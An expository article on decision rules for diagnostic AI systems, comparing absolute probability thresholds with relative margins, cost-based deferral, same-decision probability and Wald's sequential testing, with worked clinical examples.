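# Absolute thresholds and relative margins: when an AI system should act and when it should defer

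## The two rules and when they disagree

A diagnostic AI system takes a patient's findings and returns a ranked list of possible diseases, usually with a number beside each. Suppose a woman arrives at a clinic with chest pain and breathlessness, and the system ranks pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) first, pneumonia second and three less likely diseases below them. The system can act on the top answer, request more evidence, such as a blood test or a scan, or defer, which means passing the case to a clinician without making a decision itself.

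Designers commonly use one of two rules to decide whether an AI system should act or defer. Under an absolute threshold, the system acts when the probability of its top answer reaches a fixed level. Under a relative margin, it acts when the top answer leads the runner-up by a fixed amount. The two rules always agree on a yes-or-no question if their cut-offs correspond, but when the system is choosing among five diseases, it can act under one rule and defer under the other for the same patient.

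Without an explicit rule, the choice often varies from one system to the next. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) showed versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients, who had 49 diseases between them. The models had only that evidence and the definitions of the three actions to go by. In 137 of the 200 situations, the three models did not all choose the same action. Errors in either direction can do harm. According to *Safe to Stop?* (2026), a diagnosis agent that stops too early can miss a serious disease, and one that stops too late wastes tests and may put patients through unnecessary procedures.

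### Scores and probabilities

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of K possible answers. For each answer it computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of answer i, and the sum runs over all K answers. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

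Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, write the top probability in a form that makes its ingredients plain. If z₁ is the largest logit, dividing through by exp(z₁) gives

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(z₂ − z₁) + exp(z₃ − z₁) + … )

So the top probability depends on the gap between the top-ranked answer and every other answer, including low-ranked ones. This causes most of the disagreement between the two rules.

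A diagnostician would like to know the posterior probability of each answer, which is its probability given the evidence so far. Softmax outputs have the right form for this, but they can be read as error rates only if they are calibrated. The possible answers can also include "none of these". For example, the agent in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) assigns a probability to each disease it tests for and another to the patient having none of them.

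When a system is allowed to decline to act, its accuracy over all cases no longer describes it well, and two other measures are more useful. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts. Selective error, which Heng and Soh (2025) call selective risk in *Know When to Abstain*, is the error rate among those cases. If a system sees 1,000 patients, acts on 600 and gets 30 of those wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective error is 5%. Yang and Wu's "autonomous coverage" is coverage in this sense. It includes wrong decisions as well as right ones, so a high value doesn't by itself show that the system performs well.

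Raising the cut-off lowers coverage and is meant to lower selective error too. How well this works depends on how the system's confidence score ranks the cases. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes an ideal score as one that ranks every correct prediction above every incorrect one, so that raising the cut-off removes the errors first. If two scores rank all cases in the same order, the rules built on them differ only in the scale of the cut-off.

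### The rules as formulas

Write the probabilities in descending order, p₁ for the top answer, p₂ for the runner-up, and so on. The absolute threshold is

act if p₁ ≥ t

and the relative margin, in its simplest form, is

act if p₁ − p₂ ≥ m

When the condition fails, the system asks or defers. Neither formula determines which, because that depends on whether any remaining test could change the result.

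The threshold rule is older and more familiar than the margin rule. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives Chow's (1957) version, in which the system names the most probable answer if its posterior probability reaches a cut-off and otherwise rejects the case. The margin rule has several forms, and a cut-off set for one can't be used for another.

The difference p₁ − p₂ is the probability margin. The log-odds margin is log(p₁/p₂), the logarithm of the ratio between the top two. In a softmax classifier both probabilities have the same denominator, which drops out of the ratio, leaving

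log(p₁/p₂) = z₁ − z₂

A system can therefore calculate this margin from the logits without computing probabilities. In natural logarithms, a ten-to-one lead is a log-odds margin of 2.3. Liang and colleagues trace the logit version to a handwriting recogniser that LeCun and colleagues described in 1989. The recogniser used this margin to reject characters, but there was no detailed analysis of why this worked.

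Some systems rank answers by points and never produce a probability. Their margin is a lead in points, and INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for internal medicine from 1982, used one. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, who study rare-disease diagnosis, give the reason a lead in points can be more useful than the points themselves. They split each disease's score into a part common to every disease for that patient and a part specific to the disease:

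score = b + r

If something in a patient's record raises every disease's score by 20 points, the top score rises by 20 but its lead over the runner-up doesn't change. The patient would then look like a more certain case under a threshold on raw points, but not under a margin. The shared increase isn't necessarily just noise, since a high common level can also be a sign that the list of diseases fits the patient. Jiang and colleagues add that if the points behave like logits up to a constant scale, a lead in points is a log-odds margin multiplied by that constant.

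The last form uses votes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) analyses nine workers voting on a question with two possible answers. With n votes and a lead of m, the winning side must have (n + m)/2 votes and the losing side (n − m)/2, so a lead of three among nine is always six to three. With more than two possible answers, the same lead allows other splits. The winner could have four votes and five other answers one each, which would give the winner 44% of the votes instead of 67%. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the number of votes also varies, because the system draws answers from a language model until one of them is k votes ahead. A lead of three could then be three votes to none, or 23 to 20.

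### With two answers the rules are the same

If there are only two answers, the runner-up has whatever probability the leader lacks, so p₂ = 1 − p₁ and

p₁ − p₂ = 2p₁ − 1

When there are only two possible answers, the top probability reaches a threshold t when the probability margin reaches 2t − 1. A threshold of 0.75 is therefore a margin of 0.50, and a threshold of 0.95 is a margin of 0.90. The equivalent log-odds cut-off is log(t/(1 − t)), which for a threshold of 0.90 is log 9, or about 2.2. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reaches the same result from the softmax formula, where the sum over rivals has a single term and the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits.

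In a yes-or-no screening task, the only choice is therefore where to put the cut-off, not which rule to use. Papers on two-answer classifiers use the two scales interchangeably. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measure confidence as half the log-odds, which is zero when the classifier gives each answer 0.5. They use "margin" in a different sense, to mean that confidence with a plus sign when the prediction is right and a minus sign when it is wrong. Computing this margin requires knowing the correct answer, so it cannot serve as a rule for acting.

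### With more answers the order can flip

Take two patients, each with five candidate diseases.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.55, 0.40, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.45, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14, 0.13 |
| Top probability | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Probability margin | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Ratio of the top two | 1.4 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Log-odds margin | 0.32 | 1.17 |
| Threshold of 0.50 | act | ask or defer |
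| Margin of 0.25 | ask or defer | act |

A system with a threshold of 0.50 acts on patient A but not on patient B, while a system with a probability margin of 0.25 acts on B but not on A. Changing the cut-offs cannot make either system act only on the patient the other chose. Any threshold low enough for the first system to act on B also lets it act on A, and any margin small enough for the second to act on A also lets it act on B.

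The two patients are uncertain in different ways. For A, the diagnosis has narrowed to two diseases, and one test that distinguishes them might settle it. For B, one disease is much more likely than any other single disease, but less likely than all the others combined. If the probabilities are right, acting on the top diagnosis would be a mistake 45% of the time for A and 55% of the time for B.

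The two rules can rank a pair of cases in opposite orders with only three possible answers, even when both top answers have probabilities above one half. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) gives two images with probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). The top probability ranks the first image higher, while the probability margin ranks the second higher, at 0.32 against 0.21. The choice of score changes the order in which the images are accepted but not the class predicted for either.

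A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. Let r be the total probability of every answer from third place down. Then

log(p₁/p₂) = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + log(1 + r/p₂)

The first term on the right is the log-odds that the top answer is correct, which rises and falls with the top probability. The second term is the amount the margin gains when the remaining probability is split among several answers. For patient A, r is 0.05 and the runner-up has 0.40, so the second term is 0.12. For patient B, r is 0.41 and the runner-up has 0.14, so the second term is 1.37, which is more than the entire margin. Heng and Soh prove that the log-odds margin can rank cases as well as the top probability does, but their proof relies on the second term being small. Besides calibration, they assume that the answers from third place down have far less probability combined than the runner-up has alone.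 Patient A roughly meets that condition, but patient B clearly does not.

The lower-ranked answers can even change which of two cases has the higher top probability when the evidence hasn't changed. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* compares a case with logits (−2, −3, −3) and a case with logits (0, −0.1, −3), whose top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512. Dividing every logit by three, a routine adjustment that doesn't change the predicted answers, turns these into 0.411 and 0.428, so the second case now has the higher one. The gap between the top two logits starts at 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, and it is still larger in the first case after the division.

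A top answer with a probability above one half may still be unsafe to act on. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* describes three work-ups in which the wrong disease initially ranked first, with a probability of 0.50 or more. If the agent had applied a threshold of 0.50 after reading the patient's history, it would have stopped at the wrong diagnosis in all three. Instead, it kept ordering tests and reached the correct diagnosis in all five runs of each case. A margin rule would have kept the agent from stopping early only if the runner-up was close enough to the top answer.

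### What a lead implies about the top answer

A margin constrains the top probability, p₁, because the probabilities sum to one. Suppose there are K answers and the probability margin is m, so the runner-up has probability p₁ − m.

The top probability is highest when the runner-up has everything that is left. The two then sum to one, so p₁ + (p₁ − m) = 1, and p₁ = (1 + m)/2. It is lowest when the remaining probability is spread as evenly as possible. No answer can exceed the runner-up, so the flattest arrangement puts all K − 1 rivals level at p₁ − m. Then p₁ + (K − 1)(p₁ − m) = 1, which gives p₁ = (1 + (K − 1)m)/K. Together:

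(1 + (K − 1)m)/K ≤ p₁ ≤ (1 + m)/2

If a system is choosing among 50 diseases and its first choice leads the second by 0.4, the first choice has a probability between about 0.41 and 0.70. It is 0.41 when the other 49 diseases have about 0.012 each, and 0.70 when one other disease has the remaining 0.30. A clinician who knows only the margin cannot tell which of these situations the patient is in.

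The distance between the limits is (K − 2)(1 − m)/(2K). It is zero for two answers and shrinks as the required margin grows. With 50 answers and a margin of 0.9, the top probability must lie between 0.90 and 0.95, which leaves little room for disagreement between the rules. The choice of rule therefore matters most at moderate cut-offs, and difficult differential diagnoses often produce numbers in that range.

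Ratios guarantee much less. If the top answer is R times as probable as the runner-up, the same reasoning gives

R/(R + K − 1) ≤ p₁ ≤ R/(R + 1)

When the top answer is ten times as probable as the second, its minimum probability depends on the number of answers. With five answers, the top one has a probability of at least 71%. With 50, it can be as low as 17%, with the other 49 at 1.7% each. One of the systems that Jiang and colleagues tested ranks 8,553 disease entries, and on a list that long the top probability can be near 0.1%. These are worst cases, since real lists seldom spread the remaining probability so evenly. Still, a ratio cut-off chosen on a short list does not carry over to a long one. A probability margin is more reliable here, because the top answer's probability is always at least as large as the margin.

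The two kinds of margin can also disagree. In the 50-answer case just described, the leader at 17% is 0.15 ahead of its nearest rival, the same probability margin as patient A's. But the ratio between the top two answers is ten to one in the 50-answer case and 1.4 to one for patient A.

Conversely, a threshold guarantees a margin only if the threshold is above one half. A top probability of 0.90 means a margin of at least 0.80, since the runner-up can have no more than 0.10. At a top probability of 0.50, the margin on a list of 50 diseases can be anything from zero, if two diseases are tied, to about 0.49, if the other 49 are equally likely.

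## Which rule the costs of error call for

Patients A and B show that the two rules can lead to different decisions. Which rule is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a deferral.

### When every error costs the same

Start with the simplest costs. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 whatever the true disease turns out to be, and deferring costs d, a number between 0 and 1. A system that acts on its top answer pays 1 whenever any other answer is the true one, so its expected cost is

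p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + … = 1 − p₁

Acting costs no more than deferring when 1 − p₁ ≤ d, or in other words

act if p₁ ≥ 1 − d

This is Chow's 1957 absolute-threshold rule, with the cut-off derived from the costs. The runner-up's probability affects the expected cost of acting only as part of a total that depends on p₁ alone. Moving probability from the second-ranked option to the fifth therefore widens the margin without changing that cost.

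If deferring costs a tenth as much as an error, the cut-off is 0.90. The cut-off falls as d, the relative cost of deferring, rises. Once d reaches 1 − 1/K, the system should never defer, because the most probable of K answers always has a probability of at least 1/K. For two answers that limit is one half, and Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri point out in *Learning with Rejection* that a random guess would then cost no more than deferring.

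With d at 0.5, the threshold that acts on patient A and defers patient B has a total expected cost of 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95. The margin rule defers A and acts on B, so its total is 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05, which is higher than the 1.00 for deferring both patients.

A hospital may not be able to say how much harm a deferral does relative to a misdiagnosis. It could instead limit selective error, for example by requiring that at most 5% of the system's decisions be wrong, and seek the highest coverage within that limit. Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, proved that this leads to the same kind of rule. Intuitively, any other rule can be improved by swapping cases. Suppose a system acts on a patient whose top answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and defers one whose top answer has a 10% chance. Swapping the two keeps coverage the same and lowers the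 expected number of errors. To rule out such swaps, every case the system acts on must be at least as safe as every case it defers, which a threshold on p₁ ensures.

The cut-off on a single case's risk is usually looser than the limit on the average risk of the cases the system acts on. Suppose the limit is 5% and there are 1,200 patients, of whom 500 have a 2% chance of a wrong top answer, 500 have an 8% chance and 200 have a 30% chance. If the system acts on the first 1,000, the expected number of errors is 10 + 40 = 50, exactly 5%. If it refused every case with a risk above 5%, it would act on only 500 patients. Franc and Prusa write the cut-off as the limit plus an amount b, which is never negative and depends on how many safe cases there are to offset the risky ones.

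The limit can also apply to coverage. If a clinic's specialists can review only 200 of those 1,200 patients, the system must act on the other 1,000 with as few errors as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) introduced this version of the problem and derived its optimal strategies. The exchange argument again leads to a threshold on p₁.

Examiners who deduct marks for wrong answers create the same incentive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose that tests of language models should state the deduction in the question. In one form of their scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

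p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The deduction is 1 point for a cut-off of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. Awarding t points for an abstention and none for an error has the same effect, and in that form the link to Chow is plain. Abstaining gives up 1 − t of the point that a right answer would earn, so 1 − t is the cost of deferring. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint of this work, words the instruction as a confidence target: answer only if you are more than t confident.

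Stating the right cut-off doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often when given a higher cut-off, but not often enough. When each wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have beaten them. The cut-offs were correct for the scoring, but the models were overconfident.

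A model can also have a cut-off that nobody stated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated one for Google's Gemma 27B from 1,000 trials. The model became more likely to abstain than answer when its confidence fell below 38.6%. By the formula above, that cut-off would suit a test that awards one point for a right answer and deducts about 0.63 points for a wrong one. Most hospitals would count a misdiagnosis as worse than that, so they would need a higher cut-off.

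### When some errors cost more than others

Chow's costs are the same for every mistake. In medicine, however, missing a clot in the lung can kill the patient, while giving an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clotting) to someone without a clot risks bleeding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out the probability of disease at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

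Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the model in terms of two quantities. B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. If the disease has probability p, treating the patient has an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. The benefit is at least as large as the harm when

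p ≥ H / (H + B)

The threshold is 50% when benefit and harm are equal, 10% when the benefit is nine times the harm, and 90% when the harm is nine times the benefit.

Suppose a disease seriously disables 25% of untreated patients. Treatment prevents 80% of those cases but causes an equally serious injury in 2% of everyone who receives it. Among 100 patients who have the disease, treatment prevents 20 disabilities and causes 2 injuries, so B is 0.18. Among 100 who don't have it, treatment causes 2 injuries and prevents nothing, so H is 0.02. The threshold is 0.02/0.20, or 10%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also allow for patients who weigh the two outcomes differently. For a patient who considers an injury from treatment twice as bad as a disability from the disease, the threshold is 20%.

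The right threshold therefore varies between patients with the same disease. The review *Operational research techniques applied throughout cancer care services* describes a model by Chhatwal and colleagues of when to biopsy after an abnormal mammogram. The model was designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years, and the risk of cancer at which a biopsy was worthwhile depended on the woman's age.

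A low treatment threshold can also justify treating a disease that isn't the most likely diagnosis. Suppose a system gives pneumonia a probability of 0.70 and pulmonary embolism 0.15. The embolism is less likely by 0.55, but with a treatment threshold of 0.10 it should still be treated if no further test is available. When a test is available, Pauker and Kassirer replace the single threshold with two, and the doctor tests patients whose probability of disease lies between them. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

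### The gap between actions

A system might return the same probabilities for two patients with chest pain: 0.46 for pulmonary embolism, 0.44 for a second disease and 0.10 for a strained muscle. In both cases the top probability is 0.46 and the margin over the next is 0.02, so both rules must treat the patients the same way. With most cut-offs, the system would defer in both cases.

For the first patient, the second disease is a type of heart attack that doctors also treat with an anticoagulant at first. The table gives each action an invented value for each disease, on a scale where 100 is the best possible outcome. Deferring has a value of 80 throughout, on the assumption that a clinician will find the right treatment but take longer.

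| First patient | Embolism (0.46) | Heart attack (0.44) | Strained muscle (0.10) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give anticoagulant | 90 | 85 | 70 | 85.8 |
| Give no treatment | 20 | 30 | 100 | 32.4 |
| Defer | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80.0 |

To find the expected value of an action, multiply its value for each disease by the probability of that disease, then add the results. For the anticoagulant this is 0.46 × 90 + 0.44 × 85 + 0.10 × 70 = 85.8, which is 5.8 better than deferring. The small margin between the probabilities of the two likeliest diseases doesn't matter here, because the system can choose the treatment without knowing which of them the patient has.

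For the second patient, the second disease is an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. An anticoagulant can make the bleeding from such a tear fatal.

| Second patient | Embolism (0.46) | Dissection (0.44) | Strained muscle (0.10) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give anticoagulant | 90 | 0 | 70 | 48.4 |
| Treat for dissection | 20 | 85 | 40 | 50.6 |
| Give no treatment | 20 | 10 | 100 | 23.6 |
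| Defer | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80.0 |

Now deferring is better than any treatment by at least 29.4. Treating for dissection is slightly better than giving the anticoagulant, although embolism is the more probable disease.

Under Franc and Prusa's general rule, the system finds the answer with the smallest expected loss and defers if that loss is greater than the loss from deferring. Chow's rule is the special case in which every wrong answer has the same loss. In the tables, this means comparing the expected value of the best action with that of deferring. The best action's value is 5.8 higher for the first patient and 29.4 lower for the second, although the gap between the top two diagnoses is 0.02 for both.

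An absolute threshold on the top diagnosis fails here as badly as a margin does. Adding up the probabilities of diseases that share a treatment can sometimes fix the threshold. For the first patient, embolism and heart attack have a combined probability of 0.90, which would pass most cut-offs. For the second patient, no treatment covers diseases with a combined probability above 0.46.

A margin is exactly the right rule for some payoffs, but they are unusual. Suppose that acting gains 1 if the top answer is true, loses 1 if the runner-up is true, and has no effect if any other answer is true. The expected value of acting is then p₁ − p₂, and the system should act when this is at least the value of deferring. If the loss is R instead of 1 and deferring is worth zero, the system should act when p₁ − Rp₂ ≥ 0, so the top answer must be at least R times as probable as the runner-up. A cut-off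 of ten to one therefore suits a task in which acting on the top answer when the runner-up is true loses ten times what a right answer gains, and every other mistake loses nothing. The second patient comes fairly close to this pattern because the dangerous disease happens to rank second, but a margin rule would have ignored that disease if it had ranked third.

### Whether more evidence could change the decision

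When acting on the current evidence looks too risky, the system must choose between ordering another test and handing over the case. The same-decision probability, which Darwiche and Choi proposed in 2010, helps with this choice. It is the probability that the system would make the same decision after seeing evidence it hasn't yet collected. To calculate it, one adds up the probabilities of every combination of results from the remaining tests that would leave the decision unchanged.

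*Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) gives the example of a system that detects intruders using four sensors. Two of the sensors are right 55% of the time, one 60% and one 65%. The probability of an intrusion is 0.50 before any readings, and the system commits to a decision once that probability passes 0.55. If the two weakest sensors both report an intruder, the probability rises to 0.60. If the two strongest both do, it rises to 0.74. Both values are above 0.55, so a system following a threshold rule acts in either case.

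The first decision is much less secure. It stays the same after the remaining two readings only if the strongest sensor also reports an intruder, and the chance of that is 53%. After the two strongest sensors have reported an intruder, the weak ones can't reverse the decision. Even if both report no intruder, the probability of an intrusion falls only to 0.65, so the same-decision probability is 100%.

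A wide margin doesn't guarantee a secure decision either. Chen and colleagues give another pair of examples, with a threshold of 0.50 and top probabilities of 0.775 and 0.599. There are only two answers, so the margins are 0.55 and about 0.20. The same-decision probability is 78% for the decision with the wider margin and 100% for the other. It depends on how strong the remaining evidence is, and the current probabilities contain no information about that.

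A decision that no further evidence can change may still be wrong. In the example with a probability of 0.599, the top answer will be wrong about four times in ten, and the remaining sensors can't help. If that error rate is too high, the system should stop asking and defer. The same-decision probability helps a system choose between asking and stopping, while the costs of error determine whether it should act or defer once it stops.

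The result can be sensitive to the cut-off, and Renooij (2018) analyses this sensitivity in *Same-Decision Probability*. In the intruder example, lowering the cut-off from 0.55 to 0.54 raises the first situation's same-decision probability from 53% to 76%, because one more combination of readings then leaves the decision unchanged. The calculation is also difficult for large models because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tests. Chen and colleagues' exact algorithm handled some artificial networks of up to 100 variables.

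The same-decision probability also doesn't account for the stakes. A test with a 2% chance of changing the decision may still be worth ordering if it's cheap and the disease is deadly.

### Deferring to an expert who can be wrong

Chow's rule uses one cost of deferring for every case. If the case goes to a person who is sometimes wrong, that cost depends on how well the person handles this particular kind of case. Let e be the probability that the expert will be right about the case in hand, and let f be the price of the expert's time, measured on the same scale as an error. Deferring then has an expected cost of 1 − e + f, and acting has an expected cost of 1 − p₁, so the rule becomes

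act if p₁ ≥ e − f

Suppose a hospital has 100 X-rays of adults and 100 of infants, and its radiologist's time costs nothing. The system gives its top answer a probability of 0.80 on each adult X-ray and 0.70 on each infant X-ray, and these probabilities are accurate. The radiologist is right on 95% of the adult X-rays but, having seen few infants, on only 60% of the infant X-rays.

| Policy | Expected right answers out of 200 |
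|---|---|
| System acts on every case | 150 |
| System defers every case | 155 |
| Cut-off of 0.75: act on adults, defer infants | 140 |
| Compare system with radiologist: defer adults, act on infants | 165 |

No cut-off on the system's own probability can produce the best policy. Any cut-off low enough to let the system act on the infants also lets it act on the adults, where the radiologist is better. A cut-off of 0.75 does worse than no rule, because the system defers the cases the radiologist finds hardest. A margin has the same defect, since it uses only the system's scores.

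Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, describe deferral to a person as a special case of abstention. Like Cortes and colleagues, they let the cost of abstaining vary from case to case. In practice, the hospital would have to estimate e from the radiologist's past readings of similar X-rays, and it may have few of these for the cases where the radiologist's accuracy is in doubt.

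### When the scores are imperfect

So far the system's probabilities have been assumed accurate. Cortes and colleagues accept that a threshold is optimal for a classifier that knows the true probabilities, but they object that designers choose real classifiers from a limited family, such as those that separate the answers with a straight line. The score of the best classifier in that family may be a poor guide to which cases it should defer.

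They give an example with a single measurement, x. The best available classifier answers "yes" above a point θ and "no" below it, and its confidence is the distance between x and θ. The right policy is to defer every case below another point, η, for instance because the answers there are no better than coin tosses. A confidence rule can't do this, because it can only defer cases within a set distance of θ on either side. It therefore acts with high confidence on cases far below η.

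One reply is to recalibrate the scores by replacing each one with the share of correct answers observed at that score. That can work in this example because the score x − θ still shows where each case lies, so a sufficiently flexible adjustment fitted to past outcomes would give cases below η a probability near one half.

Recalibration can't recover information that the score never contained. Mao and colleagues describe cases as points in a disc crossed by two lines. On one side of the first line, both answers are equally likely. On the other side, the second line separates the two answers perfectly. They use the example to criticise classifiers that treat "abstain" as one more answer with its own score, but it also shows a problem with confidence thresholds. If confidence is the distance from the second line, a case where both answers are equally likely can have the same score as a case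 where the answer is certain. Recalibration would give both cases the same intermediate probability, which would be correct on average but wrong for each case.

The alternative is to train a rejector, a separate function that decides from the case itself whether the system should act. Cortes and colleagues train the classifier and the rejector together, and report a notable improvement over the best existing confidence-based method. Mao and colleagues also study a version that trains only the rejector and leaves the classifier unchanged, which is useful when retraining the classifier would take days. On three standard image datasets, this version consistently outperformed the leading methods that give "abstain" its own score.

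Franc and Prusa show that for any fixed classifier, however poor, the best policy is to defer the cases in which its true expected loss is highest. The threshold rule therefore holds despite the objection, provided that it uses the right score. That score doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it puts the cases in the right order. Franc and Prusa trained a function to produce this order and tested it on ten classification problems with between 2 and 26 possible answers. They report that it outperformed both the estimated probabilities of a logistic regression and the raw scores of a support vector machine, another common type of classifier.

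Cortes and colleagues include the cost of deferring in the training objective, so a hospital that revises this cost would need to train a new rejector. With Franc and Prusa's trained function, the hospital would only need to move the cut-off.

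## Stopping while evidence is still arriving

A system that can order more tests applies its rule again after every result. This gives it many chances to act on a misleading run of early findings, but each extra test takes time and money. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald showed how to balance the risk of error against the number of tests when there are only two possible answers.

### Wald's test for two answers

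Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a patient has an infection and can repeat a cheap blood test as often as it likes. The test is positive 80% of the time in infected patients and 20% of the time in uninfected patients. Assume for now that an error in one reading doesn't make an error in the next more likely.

The likelihood ratio measures the evidence so far. It is the probability of getting these readings from an infected patient, divided by the probability of getting them from an uninfected one. It starts at 1. Each positive reading multiplies it by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each negative reading divides it by 4. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) describe in *Beyond boundaries*, uses this ratio as follows:

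1. Choose an upper cut-off above 1 and a lower cut-off below 1, for example 20 and 1/20.
2. Take a reading and update the ratio.
3. Stop and diagnose an infection if the ratio is at least 20. Stop and rule one out if it is at most 1/20. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

If the readings are positive, positive, negative, positive and positive, the ratio after each reading is 4, 16, 4, 16 and 64. The clinic stops after the fifth reading and diagnoses an infection.

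An upper cut-off of 20 keeps the rate of false alarms at or below 5%. Any series of readings that ends in a diagnosis of infection is at least 20 times as probable in an infected patient as in an uninfected one. The same ratio holds when the probabilities of all such series are added up, so an uninfected patient's chance of being diagnosed as infected is at most a twentieth of an infected patient's, and therefore at most 5%. This limit holds however many readings the clinic takes, so the clinic can check the ratio after each one without correcting for the repeated checks.

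The true error rate is often lower than the limit because the ratio moves in jumps. Here it can only be a power of four. A ratio of 16 is too low, so the clinic stops at 64, when positive readings lead by three. Wrong diagnoses are exactly 1/64 as common as right ones, which makes the error rate 1 in 65, or 1.5%.

On average, the clinic needs 4.8 readings to reach a lead of three. If it took a fixed number of readings and followed the majority, it would need 11 to get the error rate below 1.5%. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same limits on the two error rates has a smaller average number of readings, whether or not the patient is infected. The proof assumes that the readings are independent and all come from the same distribution. The result also covers only the average, and about one patient in 40 would need more than 11 readings.

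When there are two possible answers, Wald's test is both an absolute threshold and a relative margin. The clinic multiplies the odds before testing by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds. If 10% of its patients are infected, the odds before testing are 1 to 9, and a likelihood ratio of 64 raises them to 64 to 9, a probability of 88%. To reach a threshold of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, the clinic needs a likelihood ratio of 19 × 9 = 171. The log-odds margin is then log 19, so stopping at a probability of 0.95, a likelihood ratio of 171 or a margin of log 19 is the same rule.

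Wald's guarantee assumes that one of the two descriptions is true. Tartakovsky (2024) notes that the test may perform poorly when neither is true. If a mild infection makes half of the readings positive, the test takes nine readings on average to reach a lead of three, and that lead is equally likely to be positive or negative.

### Extending the test to many answers

One of the two natural ways to extend Wald's test to a list of diseases is to stop testing once the posterior probability of one hypothesis passes a fixed level, as Baum and Veeravalli proposed in 1994. This rule is an absolute threshold applied after every observation, and several clinical systems use it. *Asymptotic efficiency of a sequential multihypothesis test* (Veeravalli and Baum, 1995) adapted it to decisions in which some errors are worse than others.

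The alternative is to stop when the evidence favours one hypothesis over every rival by a required ratio. If all hypotheses start out equally probable and the required ratio is the same for every rival, this rule amounts to requiring a log-odds margin over the runner-up, because a hypothesis that leads the runner-up by the required ratio leads the rest by at least as much.

The required ratio can also differ from rival to rival. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a version that the statistician Gary Lorden analysed in 1977, with a separate cut-off for each pair of hypotheses. When observations are cheap, a nearly optimal cut-off for naming disease i rather than disease j is proportional to

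(prior of j / prior of i) × (loss from naming i when j is true) / (cost of one observation)

The formula also corrects for the jumps in the ratio. Suppose mistaking an aortic dissection for an embolism does 100 times as much harm as mistaking a strained muscle for one. Other things being equal, the lead that embolism must have over dissection is then 100 times as large as the lead it must have over muscle strain. This fixes a weakness of the ordinary margin, which doesn't account for a dangerous disease that ranks third.

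With equal priors, the ratio test compares the leader with its closest rival, while the posterior test compares the leader with all its rivals combined. The two tests differ most when many rivals are about equally probable.

To see how this affects the number of tests, suppose a patient has one of 50 equally likely diseases, and each test result doubles the odds of the true disease against each of the others. Real results would fluctuate, but assuming a constant doubling keeps the comparison simple.

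| Ratio cut-off | Readings needed | Posterior cut-off | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 5 | 0.95 | 10 |
| 1 million to 1 | 20 | 0.999999 | 26 |
| 1 trillion to 1 | 40 | 0.999999999999 | 46 |

The posterior test always takes five or six more readings because it must overcome the combined probability of the 49 rivals. That doubles the number of readings in the first row but adds only 15% in the last.

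### What asymptotic optimality means

*Multihypothesis sequential probability ratio tests* (Dragalin, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 1999) proves that both tests are asymptotically optimal. As the permitted error rates approach zero, the ratio of each test's average number of observations to the smallest average possible under the same error limits approaches 1. The paper proves the same for the average of the square, the cube or any other positive power of the number of observations. It also extends the result to some cases where observations depend on one another or their distribution changes over time.

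The table shows why. A system that must almost never be wrong uses most of its observations to distinguish the true answer from the most similar alternative. Both tests need that evidence, so the differences between them become a small part of a long run.

These differences matter at ordinary error rates. Ten unnecessary observations add 1% to a run of 1,000 but double a run of ten. A clinic that accepts a 5% error rate and can order four or five tests is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. It also orders different tests, usually once each, instead of taking as many readings as it needs.

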